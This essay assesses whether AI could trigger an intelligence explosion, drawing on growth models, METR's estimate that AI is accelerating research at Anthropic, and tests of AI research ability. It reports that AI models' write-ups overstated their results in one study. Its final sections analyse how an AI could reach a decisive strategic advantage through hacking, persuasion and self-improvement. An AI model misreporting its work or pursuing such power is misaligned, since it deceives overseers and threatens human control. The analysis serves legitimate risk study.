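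Suppose that capability doubles each generation and that the first five generations take 26, 13, 6.5, 3.25 and 1.6 weeks, or about 50 weeks in total. If generation times kept halving forever, capability would approach infinity by week 52. But suppose no generation can take less than a week, perhaps because some training run can't be made any shorter. Capability would then double every week after week 50, which is exponential growth, and ten more weeks would bring another thousandfold increase. A minimum generation time therefore prevents capability from approaching infinity in a finite time, but it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, which only requires years of progress to happen in months.

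The first nuclear reactor shows how much the time between generations matters to the speed of growth. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) describes this reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. A few of these emerged only after a delay, so the reaction took two minutes to double and the team had time to shut it down. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge almost immediately, had multiplied by 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

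Scaffold edits take far less time than training runs, and Ord adds an even slower feedback loop, designing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines, which takes decades. The fast loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better, and he expects them to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. Long training runs might get shorter. Forethought imagines a 30-fold gain in training efficiency, with developers using a factor of three to finish sooner and the remaining factor of ten to train a larger model. Repeating this could greatly shorten training. Ord accepts that training times could fall substantially but thinks they are very unlikely to approach zero.

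He therefore expects growth to speed up while AI takes over the research and the time between generations falls, then to continue at a fast exponential rate, and finally to level off near some ceiling. He also points out that the danger doesn't depend on the shape of the growth curve. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, a decade's progress would happen every year.

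Growth figures from a short period can't show which path AI is on. If monthly growth went from 10 to 20 to 30 percent and kept rising by 10 points a month, the curve would never become vertical, even though the first three figures make it look as if it would. Measurements of how much AI speeds up research inside companies have the same limitation.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad gives the fullest case against an explosion, by which he means a sustained acceleration that takes AI many orders of magnitude beyond people. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He doubts it mainly because research gets harder as it goes on. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount, adjusted for inflation, led to fewer than one. Replacing human researchers with AI doesn't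 change this, because the easy discoveries have already been made.

β already measures this effect, and it prevents an explosion only if it is larger than λ. Showing that research gets harder does not establish that. Thorstad's own example of computer chips suggests a β smaller than λ. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep chip capacity doubling every two years rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while capacity doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore yielded roughly five doublings of capacity. If the added capacity could itself have done the research, such returns would have made progress accelerate. The comparison is imperfect, because the industry also needed ever more expensive factories.

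Thorstad's stronger argument is that high returns need not last. World population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a model from 1960 predicted it would become infinite by 2026, but it is now levelling off. Forethought agrees that returns to AI research must eventually fall to nothing, so they disagree about how much AI could improve before then.

Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence that the returns can stay high for a long time. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, although each brought large gains in ability. He adds that human history may be a poor guide because people have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves bigger or faster brains, as an AI could. The evolutionary record is weak evidence about engineering, because natural selection finds improvements in a very different way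 from researchers.

Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess, Go and weather prediction. But strength at chess and Go is usually given as an Elo rating, which Ord notes is logarithmic. If a program's Elo rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. This weakens the evidence from games, but not the evidence from weather prediction. It also shows that a claim about exponential growth in "intelligence" means little until someone says how to measure intelligence.

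### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a million automated researchers sharing one data centre might spend most of their time waiting. This could prevent an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Past software gains may have depended on growth in computing power, which let researchers find methods that work only at larger scales. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers could not move to still larger scales, and they might run out of new ideas much sooner.

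Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a training run that once needed a data centre can be done on a laptop, researchers can do far more runs on the chips they have. They can also learn from small runs, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. Finally, AI systems doing the research could think longer about which experiments to run, catch bugs beforehand and stop a run as soon as its result was clear.

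These replies show that fixed hardware wouldn't stop progress, but not that progress would accelerate. Small experiments sometimes give misleading results, and more efficient tests help only while there are good ideas left to test. This objection is the main reason the estimated range for *s* extends below 1. But outside the thought experiment, companies would keep buying chips, so a shortage of computing power is more likely to slow an explosion than to prevent one permanently.

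### Work that AI cannot do or cannot share out

Suppose AI could do nine-tenths of the work of AI research instantly, while the last tenth took as long as before. The whole process would be only ten times faster, and no further improvement in AI could change that, so a single permanent bottleneck is enough to prevent runaway growth. Thorstad makes this point about the components of an algorithm, but it also applies to tasks that are hard to automate, such as negotiating for electricity or judging which results to trust.

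Even a tenfold speedup would be large. If software efficiency now doubles every six months, as Forethought estimates, it would double every 18 days. The bottleneck may also shrink as more tasks are automated. The limit is a hundredfold at 99 percent automation and a thousandfold at 99.9 percent. In a model by Davidson and colleagues, bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if the remaining tasks are automated fast enough. The objection to an explosion therefore holds only if AI remains unable to do some essential task, either permanently or for long enough that people have plenty of time to react.

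Even fully automated research may be hard to divide among a million workers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of trying to double a factory's productivity in ten minutes. Hiring more engineers wouldn't help, because they have to try a change and see what happens before trying another. Many AI experiments similarly depend on the results of earlier ones. Large teams must also combine what they learn and avoid repeating each other's work.

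Standard models use a parameter, λ, to account for some of the difficulty of doing research in parallel, but they assume that each doubling of the workforce always helps by the same proportion. Trammell thinks that at any given time there is a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once. Better tools for coordinating AI agents raise that limit. If the limit rises as fast as the workforce grows, the standard prediction of an explosion holds. If it rises more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if it rises only just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, there is no explosion. Nobody knows which is right. Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

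### Whether intelligence is the right thing to amplify

François Chollet, the engineer who created the machine-learning software Keras, doubted that improvements in AI would compound into an intelligence explosion. In a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, and is not a quantity in the brain that its owner could increase at will. He also argued that it is always specialised for particular problems. He observed that people with exceptionally high IQs seldom achieve exceptional things, and inferred that their circumstances must often limit them. In his view, most human ability is in the books, tools and institutions that civilisation has built up. No single human brain can design a better brain, and Chollet saw no reason why a single AI should do what only a whole civilisation has managed.

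He also thought that self-improving systems already exist and do not improve at a runaway pace. Science, for example, produces tools that improve science, but he thought its progress had been roughly steady even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. New discoveries get harder to make, researchers need longer training, and larger fields are harder to coordinate.

The point about circumstances is a strong objection to a seed AI reaching superintelligence by reasoning in isolation, but a much weaker one to a company of AI agents with laboratories, libraries and data centres. Those agents would have most of what Chollet says a brain needs. They would start with civilisation's knowledge and could copy new skills to one another without years of schooling. The comparison with science is harder to dismiss, although it depends on how one measures progress. Also, more efficient software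 would let AI agents doing research double their number, which human scientists cannot do by making a discovery. If Chollet is right, an intelligence explosion would have to come from a growing population of AI workers in contact with the world, and waiting for real experiments would slow it down.

### Ceilings and decisions

Physical limits will stop any explosion eventually. Chips use energy, transistors cannot be much smaller than atoms, and even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn some facts. Ord warns against assuming that growth would continue until it reached these limits. It could stall much earlier if the training data lacked some kinds of knowledge, or if neural networks had reached their best possible performance.

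A ceiling on intelligence defeats premise 2 only if it lies close to human ability, because a ceiling well above that would stop the growth only after superintelligence had arrived. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped just short of the maximum. The human brain also had to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and data centres face neither restriction.

Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people would refuse to build such systems or stop others from building them, or that an AI would see no advantage in creating a successor. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they agreed that the United States would not try to prevent such an AI from being built, because trying would make a foreign power more likely to build one first.

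## How far AI already speeds up AI research

AI companies use their newest models to help build the next ones, often before releasing them, so researchers can start testing premises 1 and 2 without waiting for an AGI. If premise 1 is right, AI should be able to take over the work of improving AI. If premise 2 is also right, progress should get faster as this happens. By December 2026, AI could do much of the engineering in AI research but was still poor at original research. Progress had sped up in at least one leading company, but nobody could tell whether it would keep accelerating.

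### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, publishes the best-known measure of what AI can do alone. This measure, called the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would take. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains the calculation. Researchers time human experts on many tasks, which take from a few seconds to several hours or more. They then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, and find the length at which it reaches 50 percent.

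A simple curve of this kind is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person would need, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how sharply success falls off. Suppose *b* is 1 and the horizon is 27 hours. The model would then complete 80 percent of tasks that take a person 6.75 hours and 21 percent of those that take 100 hours. A long horizon is therefore compatible with frequent failure on much shorter work.

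The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. They estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year. If that continued, models would reach one working month, about 167 hours, some nine months later. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

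These are mostly software tasks with answers that a computer can check. METR also tried some tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find models improving on tasks that are hard to score, but the speed of that improvement can't be inferred from a doubling time for checkable tasks.

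METR's time-horizon graph is weak evidence that AI may soon replace a large part of the knowledge workforce, although Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share it as a sign of this. The graph also doesn't show who or what is causing the progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI ability, mostly in programming and mathematics. The speedup seems to have come with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. An improvement in training methods can speed up progress even if people invented it without AI's help.

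### Trials with people

Other experiments measure how much AI changes the speed at which people work. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the 19 percent figure is out of date. The mistaken belief still matters because several later estimates rely on what staff at AI companies say about their own productivity.

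Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 included a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

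METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a later pilot, did not rely on self-reports. It randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes an existing model, or trains it further. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

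This is small but direct evidence that newer models are more useful for improving the code that trains models. It covers one task, whose running time anyone can measure. Because everyone had an AI model, it does not show how much faster either group was than people working without one.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside study so far of AI research inside a company. The study took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

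METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate it had managed between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Bot Mutiny gives these estimates of how much faster the index has risen since October 2025:

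| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models might be less tuned to such tests than its competitors' models.

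METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. If so, and if progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and progress without it would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause.

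Outsiders can't check the attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it disclosed the redactions. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the question.

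The redactions matter even more for premise 2. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Defenders of an intelligence explosion hope to establish exactly this, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

Some of the published data also fit a smaller acceleration. A forum user called dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it matched a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, plus progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Training a larger model can produce a jump without any help from AI. But a jump alone does not fit the graph well, so this account still includes some acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a jump and no other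 change, so the case for acceleration depends on models that Anthropic had not released.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that Anthropic commissioned the report from an organisation with close ties to the industry. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and news that its AI was speeding up its own development could have attracted investors. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of the models for the work. "Commissioned" is misleading if it suggests that Anthropic paid for the report. But METR depended on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic decided what the public could read.

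Salvaggio's criticism of the tests is stronger. The scores come from problems whose answers a computer can verify, and developers train their models on the same kind of problem. Doubled progress on these problems may not mean doubled progress in the rest of AI research, and METR acknowledges this by restricting itself to well-specified tasks.

In August 2026, Anthropic stated publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's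 July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What a doubling would mean for researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that this is because AI improves through both better software and more computing power for training, and faster researchers affect only the software.

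Let *s* be the share of earlier progress that came from software. To double the overall rate while computing power grows as before, software progress must speed up by a factor *x* such that

*s* × *x* + (1 − *s*) = 2, which gives *x* = 1 + 1/*s*.

*x* is 3 if software accounted for half of earlier progress, and 2.5 if it accounted for two-thirds. Cotra also gets a range of 2.5 to 3, but widens it to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

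Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress rises only with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up four to nine times to make progress two to three times faster. Cotra raises the labour figure to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

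The tenfold figure depends heavily on the measured increase in the overall rate of progress. Suppose software accounted for half of earlier progress. If the overall rate had risen to 1.3 times its earlier level, *x* would be 1.6 and labour would need to be 2.6 times faster. If the rate had tripled, *x* would be 5 and labour would need to be 25 times faster. METR considers both rates possible. The staff's reports can't narrow this range much, since programmers in the 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

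In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold speed-up of this kind very unlikely. It proposed testing the claim by asking whether Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected overall progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. METR's estimate therefore surprised some people who follow the subject closely.

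### What the companies report

Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) adds that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Three months earlier, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported an eightfold increase for the second quarter and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The two figures use slightly different baselines, but nobody suggests that Anthropic's research became several times faster between the spring and the summer, so the amount of code is a very poor measure of research.

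In another, more informative internal test, Anthropic repeatedly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* cautions that Anthropic produced these figures itself and that nobody had audited them.

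In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. This estimate is more relevant to premise 1 than a count of code, but it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which might overstate Claude's role. It also doesn't measure how much the work contributed, so an AI could lead a quarter of all projects without leading any of the important ones.

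Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code too (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). Its internal index of AI ability rose at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

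Both companies could be right. Anthropic may use AI more effectively, and METR's lower figure for all developers fits a speed-up that varies across the industry. The two companies also measure progress with different indexes. But *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that on November 29 Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. By this Kavukcuoglu meant AI that helps to build its successors. Either the situation changed within weeks, or the company described much the same facts more boldly. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, while the later remark is a general statement in an interview.

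### Tests of original research

Coding is only part of AI research, so Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a new training method. The standard to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the paper on it. They ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to try to find a method that improved performance as much (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

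In the full study, also titled *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models' write-ups overstated their results, which would be a serious problem in a laboratory that relied on such reports. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

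The test sets a high bar because Epoch AI picked a human success, and most human projects do not produce one. A typical researcher with the same budget might also have failed to match it. The test also involves a single invention, so the percentages are weak evidence about AI research in general. But people in AI laboratories do make such discoveries, and an AI that could not make them would leave an important part of the research to people.

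In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) left more of the decisions to the AI. They gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished papers written by people, without showing them the papers. The agents had to design and run the experiments and interpret the results, and the papers' original authors judged the work. The agents managed all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. According to Salvaggio, the agents made poor use of feedback and failed to change course when an approach was clearly not working.

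Two questions are too few to give a failure rate, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question too harshly. The pattern of failure is more convincing, because Epoch AI found a similar one when it gave six recent models tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. They tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with first attempts, and they had trouble picking out the key findings.

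### Why choosing questions may lag behind writing code

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop where experts from companies, government and universities discussed how far AI could automate AI research. The workshop's report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), divides the work into engineering and science. Engineers write the code for an experiment, fix bugs and keep the experiment running. Scientists decide which experiments are worth doing and what an unexpected result means.

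Developers can train a model in engineering by trial and error. They let it make many attempts at a programming problem, check each attempt with a program, and adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely. If a check takes a minute, one machine can run 1,440 a day. If a research direction takes three months to test, the same approach yields only four results a year. Even those may be unclear, since a project can fail because the idea was bad, because of a bug or because the experiment was too small.

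The gap might still close quickly. One company employee at the workshop described using AI tools to generate about a thousand new training environments, far more than one person could have made. The same approach could produce many small research problems with quick answers, but nobody knows how well skill at solving them would carry over to choosing a year-long project. Fast engineering can also make up for some lack of judgement. A laboratory that can try twenty ideas in a week does not need to be as good at picking the best one, if it has enough chips to test them all.

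### The claim that nobody has observed self-improvement

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi claimed at the end of 2025 that there had been "exactly zero instances" of the intelligence explosion Good had described. According to the paper, every experiment in self-improvement had made modest gains for one or two rounds and then levelled off. It also said that people had made every major advance in AI design, and that progress had followed smooth trends with no sign of acceleration.

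El Louadi's conclusion still holds for an intelligence explosion, since no AI has improved itself without limit and without people. The people who built the systems described earlier chose the tests and fixed much of the framework. But the claim that improvement levels off after one or two rounds was already doubtful in 2025, when the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score over 80 rounds. MetaRSI-v1 later produced an improver that outperformed the original over five rounds, though with shrinking gains. METR's assessment is also evidence of acceleration at a company where AI does a growing share of the research. Anyone repeating El Louadi's conclusion at the end of 2026 would have to argue that METR had misread the trend or its cause.

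Two of El Louadi's charts were weak evidence from the start. One shows a smooth line of progress, but El Louadi calculated it by applying a known formula to the growth in computing power, so it would stay smooth even if AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other compares rising research spending with shrinking annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, but gains have to shrink as scores approach the maximum of 100 percent.

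### What researchers and forecasters expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected AI to progress from helping with code to doing research more and more independently. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading AI companies.

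The figure of 20 out of 25 doesn't represent AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14 percent agreed to take part. They found some invitees by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion" and similar terms, and others through personal contacts and a training programme in AI safety, so people who consider the subject unimportant were less likely to be invited. The difference between company and university researchers is also hard to interpret, because company researchers know more about the latest models but have a stake in their success.

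Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view on whether companies would release AI that can speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep it for internal use. This matters because, in METR's later assessment, the acceleration at Anthropic was much harder to see in its public models.

In November 2026, five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published much shorter forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. Before the update, even the author who expected it soonest saw only a 50 percent chance of it arriving before 2029. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

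The main evidence for the forecast is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so the forecast is not a second, independent reason to expect rapid progress. If the estimate is too high or the speed-up does not continue, the forecast will probably be wrong too.

### Why more data may not settle the dispute

Toner and colleagues found that experts at the CSET workshop often talked past each other because they had different models of how research works. The report describes four of these models, and the evidence from 2026 is consistent with each.

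| Model | What it predicts | How it could explain the 2026 evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does more and more of the research, and each gain speeds up the next | Doubled progress is the start of the curve, and poor research judgement is a bottleneck that AI will soon overcome |
| Fizzle | AI does more and more of the research, but further gains become too hard to find | Doubled progress will fade as the easy ideas run out |
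| Amdahl's law | AI speeds up some tasks, and the remaining ones limit the overall pace | Coding has become fast, and the failures at original research show where the limit is |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do | Engineers have moved from writing code to directing and reviewing it |

In January 2026, well before most of this evidence appeared, Toner and colleagues warned that each side could explain away results that seemed to count against its view. People who expect fast progress can treat any weakness as a temporary fault in the software around the model, while people who expect slow progress can reply that AI has automated the tasks that were easiest to define and score, so rapid success with them only means that researchers reach the next obstacle sooner.

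New data can still change a reasonable person's mind if the models assigned different probabilities to the result beforehand. Suppose someone thought an explosion 20 percent likely, and gave progress at a company a 60 percent chance of doubling by late 2026 if an explosion was coming and a 30 percent chance if not. Seeing it double should raise their estimate of an explosion from 20 to 33 percent, which still leaves the slower outcomes more likely. People who had thought a doubling almost impossible without an explosion should change their minds much more.

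Repeated measurements would be more useful than a single one. If the pace at Anthropic rose from twice the old rate to three and then five times, with computing power growing as before, it would be harder to argue that progress will fizzle. If it stayed at twice the old rate for several years while AI took over more of the work, the explosion model would be harder to defend. Toner and colleagues also suggest watching how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing them and setting the direction of research. But they warn that signs of progress on that last step may not appear until shortly before AI can do everything.

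## Whether it would outperform people in every domain

Premise 3, that superintelligent AI would outperform people in the domains on which power depends, is almost true by definition. The doubtful step comes earlier, in assuming that an AI extremely good at building AI would also surpass people generally. The evidence from inside AI companies concerns only AI development, and an AI that is brilliant at that might still be poor at running a mine or winning an election.

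### Three forms of superintelligence

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide audience. By his definition, a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" across almost every field that matters. "Greatly exceeds" is vague, and Genewein and colleagues set a more exact standard, which an AI slightly better than the best person in every field would not meet. Their superintelligence would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and would take about a tenth of the time.

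*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguished. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, but it would still have to wait for laboratory results, and a one-day wait would be long enough for almost three years of thinking. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on work that splits into parts. Adding members or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do algebra and chimpanzees cannot.

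Bostrom thought that superintelligence based on speed, numbers or quality could eventually build the other two kinds, since a fast mind, for example, could do the research needed to design a better one. The distinction still matters because speed and numbers are much easier to achieve than quality.

### What software has that brains lack

Once an AI has learned contract law, its owner can run a thousand copies that know it, while every new human lawyer needs years of study. The copies can then pool what they learn. An AI can also read several books in seconds, and its owner can pause it, back it up or move it to a faster computer. Genewein and colleagues point out that all these advantages grow as computers improve. The ability to edit an AI's skills directly is a weaker advantage for now, because nobody can read a model's weights well enough to change one skill without affecting others.

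An AGI would benefit from speed, copying and shared memory from its first day, even without an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed amount of AI work falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. AI that stalled at human level could therefore still become a collective superintelligence, if its copies could divide the work.

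MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) rely mainly on growth rates in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, and they estimate that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster. Once the AI total is comparable to the human total, they expect a century's worth of technological progress within a decade.

Quality is less certain. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, has proposed that AI trained on human writing may be unable to get beyond the concepts people already have. In the DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues illustrate this "abstraction barrier" with a hypothetical modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model would arrive at general relativity. This is an intuition, since nobody has that much pre-Newtonian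 text to train on. People also needed centuries of experiments to get there. If the barrier is real, it would limit an individual AI more than it would limit a large, fast collective that could run experiments.

### From one strength to a decisive advantage

The AI might gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. He listed six strengths that could help an AI gain one, most of which require few physical resources.

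| Strength | What it could bring | Physical means it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Improving AI | A more capable version or successor | Chips and electricity |
| Strategy | Plans that reach distant goals despite opposition | None for planning, but someone or something must carry out the plan |
| Persuasion | Supporters, permissions and people to do physical work | A way to reach people |
| Hacking | Money, computers and control of infrastructure | A network connection |
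| Technology research | Weapons and other new devices | Laboratories, materials and factories, unless the product is software |
| Economic work | Money to buy whatever else is missing | Almost none for work sold online |

An AI might start with only one of these. *Superintelligence 8*, the same reading group's guide to a later chapter, gives the example of an AI that uses strong research skills to build its own social skills. An AI skilled at hacking could similarly steal the computers it needs for research. In one of the guide's discussion questions, a single strength is assumed to be enough to build the others in around a year. That would give rivals and governments a long time to notice and respond, so how quickly an AI could build the other strengths matters as much as whether it could.

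The system would also need an advantage over everyone else, including other AI systems. If capability doubles every year, a developer six months ahead of its nearest rival has a system 1.4 times as capable. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the system 64 times as capable. An intelligence explosion would therefore make a decisive advantage much more likely, while slower progress would tend to leave several systems of similar strength.

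### Mathematics and hacking

Genewein and colleagues list several new mathematical results that AI produced in 2026. One is a proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can become infinite in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Another is a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed-ups that quantum computers can offer. This second proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

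These proofs are strong evidence that AI can do original work in a demanding subject, but weaker evidence about other subjects, because mathematicians had already stated the questions precisely and a language such as Lean can check each step of a proof. Even closely related skills don't improve at the same rate. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that this OpenAI model set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics scale but scored 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

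Hacking is a more direct test of Bostrom's claim. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, for AI models to attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a small, weakly defended range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder range, Zero Energy, in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

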